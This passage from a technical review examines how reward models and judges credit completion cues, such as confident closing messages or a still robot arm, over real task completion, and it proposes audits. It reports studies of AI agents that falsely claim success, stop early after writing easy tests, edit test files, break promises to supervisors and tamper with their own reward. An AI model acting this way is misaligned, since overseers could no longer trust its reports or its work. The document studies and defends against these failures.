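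The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but small or uncertain for some comparisons on the other two.

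In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the coding task. The invented documents stated either that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
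| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar increase. Because the two copies in each comparison differed only in their documents, the documents caused the difference in behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened this effect is weaker, since it comes from one training run. The researchers examined other explanations for the rise, such as later versions learning more from the documents, and found none adequate.

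They also found larger effects in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means. These models had learned to edit the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average difference in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to edit tests.

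A reward-seeking model could falsely claim success if it predicts that its grader will accept a confident report. Højmark and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they changed what models believed about a grader but not how a grader scored closing messages.

### Coding agents that stop early

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a failure seen while training and evaluating large agents. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a few easy tests of its own, and declare the task done once they passed, even though some requirements were still unmet. The agents had not altered the evaluation or copied its expected answers, so this was not tampering.

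These are first-hand observations, but Fu gives no rates and doesn't compare training methods. Fu also reports, without figures, that forcing an agent to continue or giving it better examples helps a lot, and that the problem tends to be worse in more capable models.

Fu thinks the agent adapts its work to a grader whose standards it has guessed. Fu supports this opinion mainly with the o3 results and other studies of whether models recognise evaluations. One of those studies fits the explanation poorly. According to Fu, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a model mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, but the rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding. The model could still have recognised the capability tests as evaluations without mentioning it.

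The reweighting rule offers a simpler explanation. If the training tests are shallow, attempts that stop early can score as well as thorough ones and better than attempts that fail, so training makes stopping early more common even if the agent has no belief about the grader. Fu gives an example from MONA, a DeepMind study, in which an agent learned to write its own tests before its program. It tested only that an empty list produced an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed but was useless for almost any other input.

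### Measured rates in newer models

Tests by developers suggest that some false reports have become less common. In one test, a model has to summarise the record of a coding session that contains failures a user could easily miss. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. It takes these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

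Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. Mythos 5.1 also cheated successfully in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

A low rate of false claims on one test may not carry over to another. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 made false claims in most runs where it had left a file unread. The improvement in coding summaries suggests that more capable models need not make more false claims, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to a particular reward.

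### Does rewarding confident closings cause false success?

Answering this question would take an experiment like the one with the drawers. Researchers would train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, reward one based on a judge's verdict on its closing message and the other based on the true state of the task, and then count each copy's false successes. None of the studies described here did this, but several tested related effects.

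In an early example, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained models in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. Models that had learned to flatter users then altered a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete, without having been trained to do so. After further training that rewarded altering the checklist, models changed their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials.

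The experiment shows that rewarding one kind of dishonesty can lead to false reports of completion, but the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models they were in training and gave them a private space for planning.

A related problem occurred in the ordinary training of Mythos 5.1, a production model. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. Although this behaviour was not a false claim of completion, it also came from a faulty reward.

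Leng and colleagues ran the closest test of confident wording, using written answers. They found that correcting the reward model brought a language model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. However, they studied confidence scores on exam answers, which are different from a false report that an agent has issued a refund.

For agents, the evidence mostly shows that false success and lenient judges occur together. Advani found that false success on tau2-bench was much more common in some models than in others, but the study compared already trained models and did not vary the rewards used to train them.

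The reweighting rule does give a reason to expect a causal effect. Advani's judges usually gave false successes more credit than honest failures. If an agent were trained with such verdicts as its reward, false successes would tend to replace honest failures, at least until the agent's average score reached that of the false successes. The change could be easy to learn, because an agent can turn an honest failure into a false success just by rewriting its last message. A reward based on the airline's database would give both attempts zero, so it would not favour the false claim.

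## Tests that separate the sign from the result

A developer can test before training whether a reward model rewards a completion cue. As in the table-wiping example, ordinary recordings rarely contain every combination of result and cue, so an auditor has to produce the missing ones and score them with the reward model.

### The four-way test

An audit of one reward model can follow five steps:

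1. List the candidate cues for the task, such as a motionless arm, a long recording or a closing message that claims success.
2. Choose one cue and make four versions of the same attempt: finished with the cue, finished without it, unfinished with it, and unfinished without it.
3. Hide the cue and check that a person can still tell from the record whether the task is done.
4. Score all four versions with the same instruction and settings.
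5. Repeat this for other attempts, then compare the effect of the cue with the effect of finishing the task.

The third step matters because a cue can be legitimate evidence when the record doesn't show whether the task was completed. If the camera never shows the cup, a resting arm is a reasonable sign that the robot has finished, and even an ideal scorer would use it.

Suppose an audit gives these average scores, which are invented:

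| | With the cue | Without the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Task not done | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Effect of the task state | 0.22 | 0.46 | |

The average effect of the cue is (0.31 + 0.55)/2 = 0.43, and the average effect of the task state is (0.22 + 0.46)/2 = 0.34. Most importantly, an unfinished attempt with the cue scores 0.70, while a finished attempt without it scores 0.61, so a developer who used this model to choose between them would keep the unfinished one. If the cut-off for success were 0.65, the model would accept every attempt with the cue and reject every attempt without it, whether or not the task was finished.

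We can't detect this reversal from either average alone. If the cue added 0.43 and finishing the task added 0.50, every finished attempt would still outrank every unfinished one. Changing the scale of the scores would also change the averages but not the order of the two attempts.

Like the stillness reward for table wiping, this model could do well on an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose 95% of successes and 10% of failures have the cue, and every attempt gets the average score for its type. The model ranks a failure above a success only when the failure has the cue and the success lacks it. This happens in 0.5% of pairs (0.05 × 0.10), so the model's AUROC would be 0.995. The four-way test finds the weakness but does not measure how often a policy would exploit it, so the check by Luo and colleagues on the starting policy's own attempts is a useful next step.

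### How many attempts to use

For each set of four versions, the auditor can subtract the score of the finished attempt without the cue from that of the unfinished attempt with it. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ independent sets, the 95% interval for their average extends on either side by about

$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With an average difference of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30, 25 sets give an interval from −0.03 to 0.21, which is too wide to show whether there is a reversal. With 100 sets, the interval is 0.03 to 0.15. About 90 sets would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. The average cue effect of 0.43 is much easier to detect, and 25 sets would be more than enough if it varied by a similar amount.

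The auditor should also report how many sets show the reversal. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an average of 0.09 means the unfinished attempt wins in about 62% of sets. With an average of −0.09, which would look safe, the unfinished attempt would still win in 38%.

A small pilot helps because the spread varies greatly between cues. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured how much edits changed a reward model's scores, using roughly 250 pairs of answers per measurement. The intervals extended by anywhere from 0.10, for a fixed closing phrase, to 0.90, for an added checklist. Measuring the checklist as precisely as the phrase would take about 80 times as many pairs. Ten edits of one video also provide much less evidence than ten separate attempts, because they share the same scene, lighting and camera angle.

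### Edits for robot videos

A simulator makes it possible to control both factors. The auditor can save the scene at the end of an attempt, then continue it once with the arm still and once with the arm moving through empty space. To change the task state, a program can put the cup on or beside the plate and render the same arm movements again. No study is known to have tested a robot reward model with the following edits, so all four are proposals:

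| Edit | What it compares | What else it changes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop short and hold still | An unfinished task with the arm at rest or moving | The video gets longer, and the arm may hide the object | Move the arm through empty space for the same length of time |
| Keep moving after success | A finished task with the arm moving or at rest | The arm may block the result or seem about to undo it | Add the same movement after a failure |
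| Cut the video early | A finished task with or without the arm's withdrawal | The video gets shorter and may lose its clearest view of the result | Cut the same number of frames from the start |
| Repeat the last frame | An unfinished task with or without a still ending | The copies are unnaturally identical and may displace earlier frames from the model's input | Repeat an early frame as many times, or film a real pause |

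The last edit can give misleading results when a model samples a fixed number of frames. If it takes 16 evenly spaced frames and the copies make up half the video, only 8 show the actual attempt. A change in score could then come from the lost frames instead of the stillness.

A small cue effect is reassuring only if the task state has a large effect. The elapsed-time control used by Liang and colleagues would give all four versions the same final score, so neither the cue nor the task state would have any effect.

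### Edits for transcripts

For a language-model agent, the auditor can take a run in which the airline's software issued the $686 refund and make a second version without the refund call, much as Mohammadi's program inserted faults. The auditor then pairs each version with the same two closing messages, one claiming success and one neutral, and compares the messages while keeping the tool record fixed.

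| Edit to the closing message | What else it changes | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The transcript gets shorter, and the customer receives no answer | Delete a neutral message of the same length | Advani tested judges without the closing message |
| Add a claim of success | The transcript gets longer | Add a neutral sentence of the same length | Proposed for agent transcripts |
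| Reword it to claim success | The tone and level of detail may change | Reword it in the same tone without the claim | Advani reworded admissions of failure |

The version without the cue should end with a neutral closing, such as "Thanks for getting in touch." It should not admit failure, because that would be real evidence about whether the task was done, and a judge would be right to give a lower score to an agent that admitted it had not issued the refund.

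A word-count detector like Advani's could be used as an extra check on the edits. If it can distinguish edited transcripts from originals after the closing message is removed from both, the edits changed something else too.

### Rewriting twice

A program can delete a message or append a fixed sentence without touching the rest of the text. Rewording usually requires a language model, which may make other changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models with plain and altered answers. In its example about the benefits of exercise, the wordier answer also mentions jogging, a daily duration and cortisol levels, so a higher score could come from the extra information instead of the length. The rewriter's style may also affect the score, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models can be biased toward the styles of particular language models.

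*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for unintended changes in rewritten answers by rewriting each answer twice. It demonstrates the problem by testing whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which should make no difference. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

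If $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is a rewrite of answer $y$ without the attribute, $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ is a rewrite with it, and $R$ is the reward, the estimate for an answer that originally had the attribute is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

RATE reverses the order of the rewrites for an answer that lacked the attribute. It averages these differences over many answers. In the vowel experiment, the average stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero. On several leading reward models, comparing long and short answers directly gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so some reports of length bias may partly reflect how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

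Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the attribute. Rewrites of closing messages could easily violate the first assumption. A rewriter might invent an amount and a date when turning "I could not issue the refund" into a claim of success, but add an apology when rewriting in the other direction, and these changes would not cancel out. Fixed templates with the same details in both versions would be safer.

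### Searching for unlisted cues

The four-way test covers only the cues on the auditor's list. To find others, Wang and colleagues had a language model read answers with their scores and propose features that might explain the differences. Other models rewrote answers to include each feature. The search kept and varied the features that raised the reward but made the answer worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers applied this search to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2.

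One of the 17 final candidates was ending an answer to a Python debugging question with "Hope this helps!" This raised the reward by 0.96, 0.93 or 0.88, depending on which of three models rewrote the answers. By comparison, bold text raised it by 0.39 on a broad mixture of prompts. Claude showed no preference between answers with and without the phrase, so the phrase did not meet the researchers' definition of a bias. It is also a friendly sign-off that doesn't claim the code works. Still, it shows that a closing phrase can raise a score without adding anything to the solution. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length would help show whether the meaning of the words matters.

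The results were less consistent for answers that claimed to have run a search and reported invented findings. These fabrications raised the reward by 2.68 with one rewriter but only 0.19 with another, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. A cue's effect can vary even more with the kind of question. Putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 2.37 for questions about conspiracy theories but lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. An auditor should therefore test a cue on the tasks that the reward model will score.

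This kind of search looks for disagreement between the judge and the reward model, so it could miss completion cues that the judge also rewards. Using the true task state instead of a judge would avoid this. The search may also miss a cue that appears in nearly every transcript. In a test with artificially added biases, the language model was most likely to propose the right feature when some answers had it and others did not.

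In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases in LLM judges. A larger model altered the worse answer in each pair, then used the judge's explanations for its mistakes to name new biases. For example, a small Qwen judge preferred answers that suggested the model could perform an action it could not, such as adding a calendar reminder, which resembles giving credit for false success. However, Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if it raised the judge's error rate by any amount, so a chance increase could be enough.

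In one reward model, *RewardExplainer* identified six possible surface biases, including padding and assertive wording, but none was specific to endings. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to guide a search for answers it misjudges. Such a search could find unfinished answers with high scores, but the auditor would still have to work out which feature raised the scores.

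### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map marks the pixels or words a score is most sensitive to, and an attention map marks those that receive the most attention. Both can suggest cues to test, such as the confident closing lines that stood out in the coding verifier trained by Jain and colleagues.

Neither kind of map shows how the model uses the marked part. When a robot puts a cup on a plate, the cup and the open gripper occupy almost the same part of the picture. A bright patch there could mean that the score depends on the cup's position or on whether the gripper has let go. Stillness and elapsed time have no particular place in a frame, and a refund call that never happened leaves no words in the transcript to highlight. The title of a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, states the wider concern.

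Written explanations of a reward model's scores can also sound plausible and be wrong. *RewardExplainer* tested GPT-4o's explanations by adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the predicted direction only 35% to 38% of the time. For explanations by models trained on the results of such tests, the rate was 38% to 48%. Poor rewrites may account for some of the failures, but an untested explanation is still weak evidence.

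*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changes a judge's internal activations along a direction associated with bias. If the verdict changes, that direction affects the judgement. Matched attempts are still needed to establish whether the direction represents a completion cue, the task state or a mixture of the two.

Another test tracks the score as an answer is written. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this for the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" scored highest. When the answer went on to say that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, the score fell at first, then partly recovered once the statement proved correct. Calling Rome the City of Love also lowered the score. The same method could show whether a score jumps when an agent claims to be done. But this reward model was designed to score partial answers coherently, and an ordinary one may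 not do so.

### When the scorer sees less of the record

A verifier may receive a shortened record that keeps the agent's claims but omits some of the evidence. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how verdicts change when a verifier sees less of the same run. They used seven models, four sets of agent runs and three ways of hiding information. The first replaced several operations with a single higher-level action, the second hid work the agent had delegated, and the third replaced earlier history with a marker.

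Among verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0% became wrong or unusable when the researchers combined operations, 30.9% when they hid delegated work, and 20.3% when they removed earlier history. The last method kept the final tool call and its result, which may help explain the lower rate.

The kind of failure depended on the verifier's instructions. The table covers runs with combined operations, and the percentages are again shares of the verdicts that were correct with the full record:

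| Instructions | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite evidence and decide whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cite evidence, then review the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The most cautious verifier lost the most verdicts but gave the fewest wrong ones. The comparison is approximate because each kind of verifier started with a different set of correct verdicts.

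Restoring the hidden information recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived without it. In a smaller test, asking again with the same reduced record recovered 22.5% to 33.1%, so some of the losses came from inconsistent answers. Restoring the names of the hidden actions and tools recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything 73.6% to 82.5%, so the details of what the tools did and returned mattered a great deal.

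These rates combine errors in both directions, and some of the runs tested judgements about safety or preference instead of completion, so they do not show whether hiding evidence makes a judge more likely to believe a false claim of success. An auditor could test this by running the four-way test once with the full record and once with a shortened record that keeps the closing message. If shortening the record made the unfinished attempt with the claim do better against the finished attempt without it, the judge would be relying more on the claim when it had less evidence.

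## Failure data and direct checks of the result

If an audit finds that a reward model rewards a completion cue, the developer can retrain the model on more failed attempts or require a higher score before counting an attempt as a success. If a program can read the task state, the developer may not need a learned score.

### Failures made from successful recordings

Most public robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so they give a model few unfinished tasks to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) made failures out of these successes by changing either the instruction or the video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure when paired with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", and an unfinished attempt when it keeps its original instruction but stops early.

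Each example has a grade from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions for which the video would deserve grades 1 to 4, and a smaller model wrote them. GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose grade did not fit. The 45,072 training examples also include some natural failures, from recordings by RoboArena, a project where people score real robot policies.

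These edits add examples that ordinary demonstrations lack. Changing the instruction gives a low grade to a video that ends like a success, including any pause or withdrawal of the arm. Shortening a video makes the recording end before the task is done. But neither edit shows the arm still moving after the task is done. The grading rules also list releasing the gripper only as a possible minor requirement, so a robot that puts a toy in the right place but keeps hold of it could still get a 4.

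The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and measured the average distance between its grades and the correct ones:

| Training data | Error across all 23 sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

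Training without the artificial failures made the model worse overall than the original, and only training on the full mixture made it better. But the artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The failures in the other 22 sources came from the same editing procedure as the training data, so part of the overall gain may come from the model learning to recognise that kind of edit.

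An 8-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the model it was built on and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini. Lee and colleagues then used it as the reward for a real robot arm. Over 20 trials per task, the success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The policies reached 75% and 90% when a person gave the reward, but only 10% and 45% when the reward came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots.

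Some of Gemini's mistakes were to score unfinished tasks as complete. In one video, the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel at the end, but Gemini gave it 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked for a description, Gemini wrote that the gripper had lowered the monkey and placed it on the towel. It also gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and said the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that Gemini fills in the usual course of events from partial evidence. They chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

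### Learning from pairs of attempts

A failed attempt is easier to rank below a success than to label with its progress at each frame. *Robometer* trains on such comparisons alongside time-based progress labels for successful demonstrations. The model receives two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video follows the instruction better. The pair may be a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, or a normal video and a rewound one. Both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length to pick the better one.

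The researchers tested how much each part of the training contributed. The table gives results on real recordings from scenes that were not in the training data:

| Training | Reward rises with time in successes | Attempts ranked in the right order | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
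| Plus comparisons with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. If no scores are tied, a tau of 0.31 means the model puts 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The first column hardly changes, so the usual test, which checks whether scores rise, would not have shown the improvement.

Comparisons helped even without real failures, because wrong-task and rewound videos served as substitutes. Adding real failures helped further, but it also enlarged the training set. In a smaller simulated version of the experiment, the training set grew from 1,709 to 3,638 attempts, and tau rose from 0.74 to 0.92.

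The difference also affected how well a robot learned from these rewards. On a single-stage task, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. The researchers report that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Changing the instructions in RoboReward's training data had therefore not fully taught it to check the object. Comparisons between tasks had not fully taught Robometer to do this either, since it rewarded opening the wrong drawer in experiments by Luo and colleagues.

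### Showing a model real failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics researchers should stop discarding recordings of bad behaviour. Using RoboArena attempts that people had scored, they measured how often ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and Generative Value Learning (the frame-shuffling method, here with GPT-5) each ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human scores. The models matched the human order on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

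Each attempt's score was the sum of its frame scores, which can favour longer attempts, so the summing may have caused some of the errors. But there was also a problem with the scores for individual frames, as two of the models kept raising them while a robot that was pouring nuts spilled them beside a plate.

The researchers then added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes are easy to see, but did not help with tool use. Adding example scores for each frame of a failure as well raised accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring.

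To obtain these scores with little effort, Tian and colleagues had the model score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way a person had. With an example scored this way in the prompt, the model sharply lowered its score when a robot dropped a wiper. It had not done so when given only descriptions and videos. The example failures came from the same tasks as the test attempts, so the improvement could be smaller for a task with no recorded failures.

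### Why training on failures can backfire

These results seem to conflict with FailBench, where five detectors trained to recognise robot failures all scored below the general models they were built on. Part of the difference may be that FailBench requires a yes-or-no verdict, while Robometer's ablation and the study by Tian and colleagues measured ranking, which can improve even if the cut-off for success is in the wrong place. RoboFAC-7B, for example, classified nearly everything as a failure. That would have been a good default answer if failures were as common in its training data as in its developers' test set.

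It also matters whether the failures are natural or artificial. Most of FailBench's failures occurred naturally, and training on artificial failures did not reduce RoboReward's error on natural ones. A detector trained on artificial failures may learn how those failures look in one laboratory instead of how to check a result.

An experiment in *Robometer* suggests that a narrow set of failures is a poor starting point for training a reward model. The researchers trained an ordinary Qwen model on the RoboFAC recordings, which include both failures and corrections. Its scores rose over time during successes, but the average gap between successes and failures was less than 0.01. When they trained Robometer further on the same recordings, the gap was about 0.3. Robometer had already learned from a million varied attempts, so it only needed to adapt to the RoboFAC data.

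Retraining on a small dataset may also weaken the model's existing abilities. Examples in a prompt avoid this risk because they leave the model's weights unchanged. FailBench does not distinguish between these explanations, so a developer should compare any retrained detector with the original on attempts by the policy it will judge.

### Requiring more confidence

A developer can make a detector stricter without changing the model. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needed a strict detector because it trained a robot policy partly on attempts imagined by a video model. The video model generated 500 attempts per task, the detector selected those that looked successful, and the policy learned to imitate them.

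The detector was a Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on real attempts. To test it, the researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand and asked the model whether each had succeeded:

| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 15 | 7 |
| Failed attempts | 8 | 10 |

The detector wrongly accepted 8 of the 18 failed attempts, or 44% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 66%). Those 8 made up more than a third of the 23 attempts it accepted. At these rates, it would accept about 290 of 500 attempts, including 100 failures.

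Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced the number of accepted failures. The stricter rule may also reject more real successes, and it cannot recover the 7 that the model had already missed, because an attempt that passes at 0.8 would normally have received a plain "yes" too.

This drawback is tolerable here because the video model can always generate more attempts. After two rounds of training, the policies succeeded in 86.8% of real trials, compared with 75.2% for policies that learned only from successful real attempts. The researchers did not train a policy with the plain yes-or-no answers, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to this gain. A high threshold would be a bigger problem in reinforcement learning on a real robot, where a policy that seldom succeeds might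 go a long time without any reward.

Raising the threshold also does not change the order of the scores. If unfinished attempts with a completion cue score higher than finished ones without it, a higher threshold rejects the finished ones first. In the restricted drawer experiments, Robometer's success test already accepted a larger share of wrong-drawer attempts than of real successes, and a higher threshold could have widened that difference.

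Setting the threshold requires labelled failures as well. Tian and colleagues point out that successes alone give almost no information about how often a model will accept a failure. A few dozen labelled attempts can reveal a serious problem, as these 40 did, but they are too few to measure a low error rate precisely.

### Reading the task state

For software tasks, a program can often check the result directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of about seven checks per task. The checks read saved files, application databases and the programming interfaces of browsers and office programs, so an agent's claim to be finished does not affect whether it passes.

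The researchers compared the checks with an LLM judge on 120 attempts that people had also assessed. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then looked at the screenshots from those steps.

| Evaluator | Same verdict as people on the whole task | Same verdict on individual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| LLM judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

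The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong answer about a requirement can change the overall verdict. Many important mistakes are tiny on the screen. For example, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the error immediately.

The programs were less accurate at first. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' assessments of the results with separate assessments by a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76 cases. On the 120 human-assessed attempts, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%, which is more than half of their final lead over the judge. The procedure covers only disagreements,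 so it would miss an unfinished task that both the program and the language model accepted.

A reward can give credit for unfinished work even when its checks are accurate. OpenComputer's reward is the share of checks that pass. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks but had an average reward of 88.4%, so its incomplete attempts averaged about 63% of the full reward. Partial credit helps a policy learn, but a developer filtering for finished tasks should require every check to pass.

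### Program checks that accept unfinished work

A program checks only the conditions that its author wrote down. If a refund check compares the amount but not the card, an agent that sends $686 to the wrong card will pass. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in existing benchmarks. For each task, they made near-misses by removing one step from the correct sequence of actions or slightly changing one value, then ran the benchmark's own check on the results.

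They applied this check to 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench. On 89 tasks, it accepted the correct solution and rejected every near-miss. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss and rejected 53% of them on average. The remaining 24 were airline tasks in which the correct solution makes no change to the database. On 23 of those, the check gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

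On those 23 tasks, the check could also accept a false claim of success. An agent could tell a customer that it had issued a refund when it had not. The database would be unchanged, as the check requires, and nothing would test the message. Advani's labels for airline conversations come from the same benchmark. If they came from a version with this gap, some attempts that Advani counted as true successes may have ended with false claims.

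The audit does not show how often real agents benefit from these gaps, because the researchers constructed the near-misses. It is useful because it tests a check before anyone trains on it. A developer can do the same with a few altered copies of a correct solution, including one that does nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also had coding agents write new checks from task descriptions. Their system tells the agent to compare the state before and after an attempt whenever that can show whether a requirement was met, and to trust the comparison over anything in the conversation. They chose this rule because the conversation is the easiest evidence to fake. In one attempt at a tau2-bench task, the customer's date of birth appeared in the dialogue, but the database had no record of an identity check. A check written without the rule accepted the attempt because of the date of birth, while the check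 written with the rule rejected it.

The generated checks mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Rejecting good work slows training and can push a policy toward whatever form the check accepts, but it doesn't reward stopping early. The researchers have not yet trained agents on these checks, so the checks' effect on a policy is unknown.

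### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they cost and in the failures they leave behind:

| Remedy | Main cost | Where it fits best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | Collecting or making failures, then retraining | Tasks that only video or text can show, when the failures resemble the policy's own | Kinds of failure absent from the data |
| A stricter threshold | Labelling some attempts and losing real successes | Filtering, when new attempts are cheap | Failures that score as high as successes |
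| Program checks | Writing, testing and repairing checks for each task or application | Databases, files, code and simulators | Requirements that nobody wrote down or that the state does not record |

The obvious way to check the airline agent's work is with a program, because the database already records refunds. Giving the customer access to the real state may also help, and this could explain why false success was rare in tau2-bench's telecom tasks.

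No database records whether a robot in a real kitchen has removed a stain. An engineer could fit a sensor to a drawer, but the table and the towel would each need a different device. Training in simulation avoids this problem because the simulator tracks every object's position, and the re-rendered reward for the drawer task relied on that data. On real hardware, a person is often the most direct check available. Guo and colleagues labelled each real attempt when they reset the robot, which adds little work if someone has to be there anyway. Tian and colleagues expect formal rules and learned rewards to complement each other, because engineers have struggled to write rules that cover the open world.

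Programs can't fully check some digital results either. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark for this reason. For instance, a diagram's file may list two boxes and an arrow without making clear whether the arrow appears to connect them. The programs' 94% agreement with people therefore applies only to tasks suited to checking by a program. Comparing stored data also can't show whether an essay answers its question or whether an agent's promise to a customer was appropriate.

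When the state records only some of what a task requires, a program can check that part and a judge can assess the rest. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that running tests alongside a trained verifier solved more coding problems than using either alone. In *Veritas*, if no evidence can settle a requirement, the agent that writes the checks marks it as unchecked instead of inventing a test. A developer can then send those requirements to a person or leave them out of the reward.
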